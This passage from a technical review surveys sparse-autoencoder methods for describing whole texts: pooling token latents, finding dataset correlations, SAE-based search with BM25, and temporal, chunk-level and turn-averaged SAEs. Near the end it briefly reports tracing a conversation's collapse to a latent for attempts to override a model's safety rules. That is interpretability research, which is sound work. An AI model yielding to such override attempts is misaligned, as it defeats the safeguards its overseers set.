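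To test this, the researchers mixed ten texts with an artificial correlation into 990 ordinary ones. One set consisted of Croatian texts full of emojis, another of discussions of baseball rules in slang. The SAE recovered the correlations. A language model that read batches of 1,000 texts was less reliable, finding the baseball correlation in all ten batches but the Croatian correlation in only one.

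Differences in length create some correlation between unrelated latents, because a long text is more likely to contain any given latent. Suppose half the texts are long and each has a 50 percent chance of containing a given latent, while the other half are short and each has a 5 percent chance. Two latents that are independent within each group then have an NPMI of about 0.25 overall. That is well below the cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues used, so this effect alone probably didn't produce their main findings.

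The most convincing of those findings concerns the training data of Tulu 3, an open language model. Among 10,000 examples, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt were correlated with latents for "hope" in the answer, because a set of mathematics answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". When the researchers tested Tulu on new prompts, it used the phrase too, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and to some extent for coding questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different model trained from the same base, never used it. A language model searching the same data for correlations didn't find this one.

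The method recovered none of the hidden correlations with a small SAE (width 16,000, for Gemma 2 2B), probably because the SAE often had no latent for the relevant property. For example, none of its latent descriptions mentioned Croatian or Slavic languages.

### Grouping and ranking texts

To cluster texts, Jiang and colleagues compare each pair by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of latents the two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. The user can first restrict the latents to a topic. When the researchers kept only the 500 latents whose descriptions were closest to "step by step reasoning", solutions to school mathematics problems fell into groups by style. One group used "First" and "Then", and another used "so" and "since". Ordinary embeddings grouped the same solutions by subject, such as money or time. But neither method matched the known labels when sorting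 tweets by sentiment or emotion. An SAE may have many latents for kinds of sadness and few for surprise, and Jaccard similarity gives every latent the same weight.

The similarity measure also penalises differences in length. If a short text has 50 active latents and a long one has the same 50 plus 450 others, their similarity is 0.1. This may be why two clusters in a general collection of texts were labelled "Abbreviated or Incomplete User Input" and "Extremely Brief and Ambiguous User Inputs".

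The pooled codes did well in a search for texts by property rather than subject. The researchers wrote 30 to 50 queries for each of six collections and scored texts by a weighted sum of the relevant latents. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding found texts about loops, while the SAE found texts that were stuck in one. The strongest baseline used OpenAI embeddings of example phrases written by a language model. By mean average precision, which rewards placing relevant texts near the top, the SAE clearly beat this baseline on chat responses, reasoning traces and short stories. The two were about level on biology abstracts and general web text, and the baseline was better on chat prompts. Combining both rankings beat either one alone on five of the six collections.

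### Search with summed codes

In text search, a long document contains more of the words in any query simply because it has more words. BM25, a search-ranking formula from the 1990s that is still widely used, corrects for this. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies BM25 to SAE latents instead of words.

They start from a dense retriever, a language model trained to represent queries and documents as vectors so that matching ones are similar. A single-vector retriever stores one vector per text. A multi-vector retriever stores one per token, and scores a document by finding the best match for each query token and adding up the similarities. This is called MaxSim. Both kinds compute token vectors internally, and *Latent Terms* uses those:

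1. Train a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents, 16 of them active per token, on the retriever's token vectors for ordinary web text.
2. Encode every token of a document and add up the codes.
3. Take the square root of each total, which gives the weights $w_j(d)$.
4. Do the same for the query to get $w_j(q)$, and score the pair with BM25.

The training involves no search queries at all. The score is

$$\sum_j w_j(q)\;\mathrm{IDF}(j)\;\frac{w_j(d)\,(k_1 + 1)}{w_j(d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\dfrac{|d|}{\text{average length}}\right)}$$

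where $|d|$ is the document's length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants with default values of 8 and 0.7. Only latents that are active in both the query and the document contribute.

The fraction levels off as $w_j(d)$ grows, so a latent can't dominate by being active a thousand times. It also shrinks for documents longer than average. In the three-token example, latent C has a sum of 4, so its weight is 2. If that text has average length, the fraction is 1.8. If the document instead contains that text twice and we measure length in tokens, C's weight rises to 2.83, but the fraction falls to about 1.55. Without the length correction ($b = 0$), the fraction would rise to 2.35.

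The remaining factor, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare a latent is:

$$\mathrm{IDF}(j) = \ln\frac{N - n_j + 0.5}{n_j + 0.5}$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents and $n_j$ is the number that contain latent $j$. In a collection of 1,000 documents, a latent found in 10 gets a weight of 4.5, one found in 400 gets 0.4, and one found in 500 gets zero. Longer documents activate more latents, so each latent appears in more documents and gets a lower weight.

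BM25 needs some terms to be rare and others common, as words are. Clavié and colleagues counted how often each latent occurs in the passages of MS MARCO, a large collection of web text, and found a roughly Zipfian curve with a group of very common latents at the top. Removing the most common 1 percent hardly affected search quality, but removing 10 percent lowered it by 8 percent. They also had Gemini 3 Pro sort the latents by type. About a third respond to a particular word, such as "bridge", and a tenth to a narrow idea, such as buying and purchasing. Most of the rest respond to a broad topic, such as archaeology.

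Scoring with BM25 instead of a plain dot product of the query and document weights raised the average score of the Nomic retriever's latents on five data sets from 0.381 to 0.582. The choice of pooling mattered much less. Maximum pooling was consistently a little worse than summing, and Clavié and colleagues attribute this to the loss of repeated weak evidence.

### Gains and losses against the original retrievers

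The main test used BEIR, a set of 15 search data sets. Scores are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results:

| Retriever | Vectors per text | Own scoring | *Latent Terms* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | one | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | one | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one per token | 0.547 | 0.500 |

BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419. When Clavié and colleagues applied *Latent Terms* to a BERT model never trained for search, the method scored only 0.245, so the useful structure comes from the retriever's training, not the SAE.

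The gain for Contriever is substantial, but the gain for Nomic may come only from tuning. *Latent Terms* tunes the constants of BM25 for each data set, as is common in search research. On the 14 data sets for which it also reports default settings, the latents average 0.527 without tuning, while Nomic's own scoring, which has no such constants, averages 0.530. This suggests that the latents match Nomic's own scoring, even though they were trained without queries.

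The multi-vector result shows the effect of pooling more clearly. MaxSim and *Latent Terms* use the same token vectors, so the drop from 0.547 to 0.500 is the combined loss from coding the vectors sparsely, adding up the codes and switching to BM25. The test doesn't separate these three causes, but adding up the codes does discard information about which latents were active on the same token.

Single-vector retrievers do worst on LIMIT, a benchmark of simple queries designed to expose how little one vector can hold. Contriever found 2.7 percent of the relevant documents in its first 20 results. With *Latent Terms* it found 51 percent, so its token vectors contained information that its single vector lost or its scoring couldn't use. BM25 on words found 95 percent. The multi-vector retriever found 86 percent with its own scoring and 83 percent with *Latent Terms*, but in the first 1,000 results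 it found 88 percent with its own scoring and 98 percent with *Latent Terms*.

### One embedding, one code

The other approach is to have the embedding model combine the document's tokens into one vector, which the SAE then encodes. A TopK SAE gives every document at most $k$ active latents, whether it is a sentence or a chapter, so the number of latents stays limited without a pooling rule or length correction. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this design for single sentences.

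The order of encoding and averaging matters because the encoder isn't linear. Suppose a text's three token vectors are the three directions at 120 degrees, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$. Encoding first gives the codes $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, and all three latents are active in their mean, $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. Averaging first gives the zero vector, because the three directions cancel, and its code is $(0, 0, 0)$.

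Real embeddings have far more dimensions, but the spark argument still guarantees unique codes in $d$ dimensions only up to about $d/2$ active latents, which is 512 for an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Pooled token codes can have thousands of active latents, so a single embedding can't always preserve everything in them, however good the SAE is. This limit may not matter for a short passage on one subject.

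Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained SAEs on embeddings of 8.8 million MS MARCO passages from SimLM, a single-vector retriever. They used BatchTopK, so the number of active latents could vary between passages. They then stored at most 24 latents per passage in one version and 65 in another to keep the search index small. The average numbers stored were 22.95 and 64.73, so nearly every passage reached the limit. The SAE in *Latent Terms* would activate up to about 1,600 different latents on a 100-token passage, according to the equal-frequency formula.

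With so few latents, a person can read the whole code. Park and colleagues gave annotators ten passages and the descriptions and strengths of one passage's latents, and asked which passage the latents came from. The annotators were right 94 percent of the time, versus 10 percent for guessing. But the nine wrong passages were random, so a rough idea of the subject was often enough to pick the right one. The codes got harder to interpret as $k$ grew. In an intruder test with ten passages, GPT-4.1 mini picked out the odd one 86 percent of the time at $k = 32$ and 76 percent at $k = 128$.

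The codes also worked for search, using a formula much like BM25 that treats a passage's total activation as its length. The measure is MRR@10, the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant result, counting only the top ten. The smaller index scored 0.343 and the larger one 0.368, well above BM25 on words at 0.183 but below SimLM's own scoring at 0.411. The latents help when words are ambiguous. For the query "when does the fall start", BM25 ranked a passage about the speed of falling objects above the right one, which the SAE codes matched through latents for October weather and for solstices and equinoxes.

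SimLM still outperformed its own latents, whereas Contriever and Nomic did not outperform theirs. One likely reason is that *Latent Terms* uses every token vector, while an SAE on the finished embedding can only lose information. The retrievers also differ, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

Training the SAE for search can make up for the loss, at least on data like its training data. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) did this for medical texts by adding a term to the training objective that makes a query's code similar to the codes of its relevant documents and different from others. On CURE, the data set they trained on, the general-purpose embedding model BGE alone scored 53.1 out of 100 on nDCG@10. Codes with 64 active latents scored 57.1, and codes with 256 scored 60.5. The gain came from the search training rather than from sparsity, since the same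 network scored 61.9 with 1,024 active latents, as many as the embedding has dimensions. On medical texts from other sources, the sparse codes mostly did worse than the original embeddings. With 256 latents, BGE's score on one such collection, MIRIAD, fell from 77.2 to 73.9.

The short codes make individual errors easy to trace. One query asked what laboratory monitoring newborn babies need when they take retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The passage with the answer ranked 23rd. It recommends blood lipid and liver function tests every three months, but never uses the words "laboratory" or "monitoring", and it activated neither the latent for laboratory work nor the one for surveillance. A passage about acne patients activated both and ranked fourth, although it doesn't mention children. Of the two passages, only the correct one activated the latent for infant health, but the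 other latents outweighed it.

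## Should features be learned from single tokens or longer passages?

Pooling describes a whole text with latents that an SAE learned from single tokens. In 2024, the writer nostalgebraist objected that training on single tokens ignores much of the structure of text. The loss treats the tokens of a passage as unrelated samples, although neighbouring tokens usually share a language and a subject. For example, an SAE makes no use of the fact that an English passage doesn't switch to Chinese for one word and then back.

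### The cost of repetition

If an SAE's latent for English has the value 1 on every token of a 100-token passage, it adds $100\lambda$ to the L1 penalty, whereas recording the language once would add only $\lambda$. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents per token also has to repeat this information. If 50 latents are active on each token, and 20 of them represent properties that hold throughout the passage, only 30 are left for everything that distinguishes one token from another.

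*Priors in Time* gives the objection a formal version. The total penalty is a sum over tokens, so reading the loss as a negative log-probability turns it into an assumption about how likely each sequence of codes is:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

Here $R$ is the sparsity penalty. A product of separate factors means the codes are independent, so a text that alternates between English and Chinese at every token is exactly as likely as one that switches language once.

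nostalgebraist predicted that latents for passage-level properties would flicker on and off. The shrinkage formula shows how this can happen, since a latent under an L1 penalty is active only where its feature is stronger than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$ and strengths of 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.45 on four successive tokens, the latent's values are 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0, even though the text is equally English throughout. In a TopK SAE, more specific latents can push the English latent out of the top $k$ on some tokens, with the same result. nostalgebraist thought many latents in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet report looked like this. The texts that activated them had an obvious subject in common, but the pattern of activity within each text made no sense.

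Language models use attention to combine information from different positions, so a single token's vector needn't be complete by itself. This weakens one possible argument for learning features from single tokens, which is that the next part of the model takes that vector as its input.

nostalgebraist's proposal was to encode only what is new at each position. The latent for English would be active once, where the language first becomes clear. After that, the encoder would leave it out and the decoder would treat it as still present, until the text switched to Cantonese, say. nostalgebraist had no specific design in mind, and warned that an SAE able to look back at earlier tokens might become hard to interpret itself.

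### Carrying latents forward

An ordinary SAE's code for a token leaves out information that its codes for earlier tokens contain. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* found that after a latent had been active, later activation vectors extended further than usual along its direction. Adding a weighted copy of an earlier code reduced the reconstruction error on later tokens. It did not reduce the error when the earlier codes came from jumbled sentences from different documents, so the benefit depended on the real context.

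The paper's own SAE gives each latent $j$ a state $h_j$ that carries over from token to token:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \rho_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \rho_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the latent's new activation at token $t$, and the learned parameter $\rho_j$ determines how slowly the state fades. The decoder takes the states as input. If a latent with $\rho_j = 0.99$ is active only at the first token of a 100-token passage, with the value 100, its state is 1 at that token and 0.37 at the last. After training, the states of most latents faded quickly, but those of a small group lasted. The slowest-fading latents predicted the subject of a text nearly as well as latents chosen using subject labels.

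This design comes close to nostalgebraist's proposal, but a state can only fade gradually. If the text switches from English to Cantonese, the state of a latent for English with $\rho_j = 0.99$ takes 69 tokens to fall to half its value. The codes also did not become much sparser. With 20 new activations per token, the design reconstructed about as well as ordinary SAEs with 20 active latents, but its states had more non-zero entries.

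*Priors in Time* lets the SAE look back directly. It splits the code into a predictable part and a new part:

$$x_t \approx D\,(z_t^{\text{pred}} + z_t^{\text{new}})$$

An attention module computes the predictable part of each activation vector from earlier vectors, using the current vector to weight them. Only the new part has to be sparse. On Gemma 2 2B, this method reconstructed activations about as well as a BatchTopK SAE. In stories, the codes for the predictable part grouped tokens by event, while ordinary SAE codes mostly grouped them by word.

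The predictable part may be less informative than its length suggests. It made up about 80 percent of the reconstruction's length on web text, but alone it explained only 17 percent of the variance, compared with 66 percent for the new part. Much of the predictable part is probably close to the average activation vector, which an ordinary SAE stores in its bias. The predictable code also poses the danger nostalgebraist had in mind, because it is dense and the attention module adds about a billion parameters, according to *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, whose own design adds 16,000.

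For written reasoning, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, encode one step of a solution at a time. The encoder is a small language model that reads the previous steps and the current one. The decoder, another small language model, sees the previous steps and the code, and has to write out the current step. It can copy a number from an earlier step, so the code doesn't need to contain it. The objective is

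$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln P(w_i \mid \text{previous steps},\, z,\, w_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_L$ are the tokens of the step and $w_{<i}$ are the ones before $w_i$. To check that the code held only new information, Yang and colleagues decoded it after the steps of a different problem. Judge models found almost nothing from the original problem in the resulting text.

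This is a looser use of the term "sparse autoencoder". The autoencoder is trained to rebuild text rather than activation vectors, its code has no more entries than the vector it comes from, and 16 to 29 percent of those entries are active. The evidence that the step code captures reasoning better than token-level codes is mixed. On school mathematics problems, a classifier using the better of two versions of the step code judged whether a step was correct with 80.6 percent accuracy, compared with 74.4 percent for token-level codes. On harder problems, token-level codes were slightly ahead, with 86.9 percent compared with 86.2 percent. The step code predicted the length of a step far better, but the decoder needs the length to write the step.

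### Rewarding agreement between neighbours

Temporal SAEs address the flickering instead of the repetition. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, set aside 20 percent of the latents for high-level properties and train with the loss

$$\|x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\text{high}}\|^2 + \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{agree}}$$

where $\hat{x}_t^{\text{high}}$ is the reconstruction from the high-level latents alone. The last term compares neighbouring tokens. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level code of a token in text $i$ and that of the token just before the sampled one in text $j$. The term for text $i$ is

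$$-\ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

plus a matching term with the two tokens' roles exchanged. It is small when a token's high-level code resembles its predecessor's and differs from those of other texts. Without the comparison with other texts, a code that never changed would get a perfect score.

On Gemma 2 2B, the largest jumps in the high-level latents between neighbouring tokens were about a third smaller than in the corresponding part of a Matryoshka SAE. The SAE explained 75 percent of the variance, compared with 76 percent for BatchTopK, and the two had equal automated interpretability scores. When unrelated texts were joined into one sequence, the most active latents changed clearly at the joins. Some stayed active in the next text, which Bhalla and colleagues take as a sign that the language model retains earlier context. But the SAE's training also favours persistent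 latents, so it may be partly responsible.

A latent that stays active throughout English text still uses one of the 20 places on every token. Comparing more distant tokens also involved a trade-off. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so, instead of its immediate neighbour, simple classifiers got 11 percentage points better at telling which passage a token came from but 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech.

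### One code for a whole turn

A more direct way to avoid repetition is to average the activation vectors before encoding them. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, did this for conversations with a chatbot, where a turn is one message from either side. For a turn of $T$ tokens, the objective is

$$\|\bar{x} - \hat{x}(\bar{x})\|^2, \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t$$

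With 128 active latents per input, a token-level SAE produces 12,800 non-zero values for a 100-token message, and the turn-averaged SAE produces 128.

Averaging also changes which features matter most to the loss. Suppose the topic of a message has strength 1 on all 100 tokens, and one unusual word adds a direction of strength 10 on a single token. In the average, the topic still has strength 1, but the word's direction has strength 0.1. Learning the topic therefore reduces the loss of an SAE trained on averages more than learning the word does.

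In one example, a chatbot gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the right answer is 88). The turn-averaged SAE had an active latent for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the strongest token-level latents concerned only digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand, but they also compared the two methods on 2,000 messages. A language model used a 24-part summary of each message to judge which of two lists of latents described it more completely. It chose the turn-averaged list over the list from token-level codes pooled by maximum 79.7 percent of the time.

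The result depends on the judge. When Der and colleagues supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format, one model's preference for turn-averaged latents disappeared and another's became stronger.

### Chunk-level SAEs

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, extended averaging to ordinary text in September 2026 and asked what the SAE should predict from the average. They took two adjacent chunks, A and B, from the same document, each 32 to 512 tokens long, and ran them through the language model separately. Write $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the chunks' mean activation vectors and $f$ for the SAE's output. Leaving out the usual term for dead latents, the three objectives are:

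- **Mean-Chunk** rebuilds the mean it receives: $\|\mu_A - f(\mu_A)\|^2$.
- **Cross-Chunk** predicts the neighbour's mean, in both directions: $\tfrac12\left(\|\mu_B - f(\mu_A)\|^2 + \|\mu_A - f(\mu_B)\|^2\right)$.
- **Joint-Chunk** does both from one code:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha}\left[\frac{\|\mu_A - f_{\text{self}}(\mu_A)\|^2}{b_{\text{self}}} + \alpha\,\frac{\|\mu_B - f_{\text{partner}}(\mu_A)\|^2}{b_{\text{partner}}}\right]$$

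In Joint-Chunk, $f_{\text{self}}$ uses all the latents and $f_{\text{partner}}$ uses only half of them. Each $b$ is the error from always predicting the average target, which puts the two tasks on the same scale. The main tests used $\alpha = 0.25$.

Mean-Chunk is essentially a turn-averaged SAE for ordinary text. If a rare word in chunk A contributes to the mean, encoding it reduces Mean-Chunk's loss, but it reduces Cross-Chunk's loss only if the word helps predict chunk B. Cross-Chunk therefore favours a passage's subject over its wording. However, an active Cross-Chunk latent is part of a prediction of the next or previous chunk, so the property it represents may not be present in the chunk that activated it.

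Wang and colleagues trained all three on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, along with a BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE that encode single tokens. All five were trained on the same billion tokens of text and had 65,536 latents, with an average of 128 active per input. Mean-Chunk explained 93.8 percent of the variance in chunk means. Predicting a neighbour is harder, and a dense network trained to do this explained only 68 percent of the variance. Cross-Chunk came close to that.

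These are the main results:

| Test | Best chunk-level SAE | Token-level SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with a high-level meaning | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) | 17.2% (BatchTopK) |
| Neighbouring chunk found in the first five results | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) | 64.1% (Temporal SAE) |
| Backtracking detected without cue words | 66% (Mean-Chunk) | under 5% (both) |

In the test of high-level meaning, a judge model read ten texts that strongly activated each of 1,000 randomly chosen latents. A latent passed if at least six of its texts shared a concept that no simple rule about wording or format could explain. A latent that detects one word perfectly would fail, however easy it is to interpret. The test therefore measures whether latents are the kind that chunk-level training is meant to produce, and about two thirds of Mean-Chunk's latents failed.

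The search test used pairs of chunks with few words in common. The SAE had to find each query chunk's neighbour among 749 candidates. Cross-Chunk's lead is less surprising because it was trained to predict neighbouring chunks. Wang and colleagues also compared codes by cosine similarity, without the BM25 weighting that greatly improved search with token-level latents in *Latent Terms*.

A separate comparison better distinguishes the effect of averaging from that of prediction. Wang and colleagues encoded scientific papers from eight fields and checked how many of each paper's nearest neighbours came from the same field. The figure was 66.6 percent for Mean-Chunk, 66.7 percent for BatchTopK and 70.6 percent for Cross-Chunk. Averaging alone made almost no difference, so the gain came from predicting the neighbouring chunk. The token-level SAEs still did better on economics and mathematics.

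### Detecting reasoning without the usual words

The largest difference was in detecting backtracking, where a writer abandons a plan and tries another. Words like "wait" often accompany backtracking, but they also appear without it, as in a request to wait by the entrance. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues chose the single latent that best identified backtracking in a set of passages. They set its threshold so that it was active on at most 5 percent of ordinary documents. A language model then rewrote other passages without the cue words, keeping the change of plan. Mean-Chunk's latent still detected backtracking in 66 percent of the rewritten passages.

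However, the rewriting put the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage, because it removed both standard cue words and the particular words that had activated those SAEs' chosen latents. The result is good evidence that these latents depended on individual words. But Wang and colleagues chose the latents using texts that often contained the cues, so the token-level dictionaries may have had better latents for the rewritten passages. Backtracking is also only one of the five kinds of reasoning they tested. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate overall.

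### What the average leaves out

Averaging codes over a whole turn most obviously loses information about words that occur only once. Der and colleagues gave a judge the descriptions of one message's latents and asked which of ten messages they came from. The judge was right 95.0 percent of the time with token-level codes pooled by maximum and 73.9 percent with turn-averaged codes. This loss may not matter to someone looking for texts about a general subject, but it probably would to someone looking for the one sentence in a contract that mentions a penalty.

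Averaging also discards the positions of the vectors, so a latent for backtracking in a 512-token chunk doesn't show where the backtracking occurs. Word order can still affect the code indirectly, because the language model computes each vector from the tokens before it. The mean also weights all tokens equally, although Der and colleagues cite evidence that language models concentrate information at certain positions, such as full stops and the last token of a name.

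The loss is more serious when tracing how a model produces an answer. A model writes one token at a time, and each depends on the ones before. If an idea at token 5 leads to a word at token 50 of the same message, a turn-averaged code includes both but loses their order. The code also can't replace the individual token vectors. When Der and colleagues used the turn-averaged SAE to rebuild single tokens, the squared error was 1.8 times the vectors' own squared length, which is worse than returning zeros. Part of that error arises because the SAE was not trained on single-token vectors.

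Averaging over each turn makes it practical to trace influences between messages with attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each latent affects later latents and the output. For a ten-turn conversation totaling 250 tokens, a graph covering four layers has about 128,000 possible nodes with a token-level SAE and about 5,000 with a turn-averaged one. In a 14-turn conversation that ended in repetitive nonsense, Der and colleagues traced the nonsense to a latent for attempts to override the model's safety rules. When they used token-level latents pooled over each turn, they traced it to latents for chemical names and the data format JSON.

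That was a single case, and they built its graph by hand. Across 300 conversations, they changed the model's activations along one latent's direction and measured the effect on another latent. The turn-averaged graphs predicted these effects less well than the token-level graphs and left more of the model's computation unexplained.

Der and colleagues tried to keep both levels with a nested SAE, which uses all its latents to rebuild each token and half of them to also rebuild the turn's average. Its error on single tokens was only 3 percent higher than the token-level SAE's, and its graphs explained more of the computation than those of either of the other SAEs. But its latents were much worse at describing a whole message. Even with the better of two pooling rules, its lists won only 31.5 percent of the comparisons for completeness.
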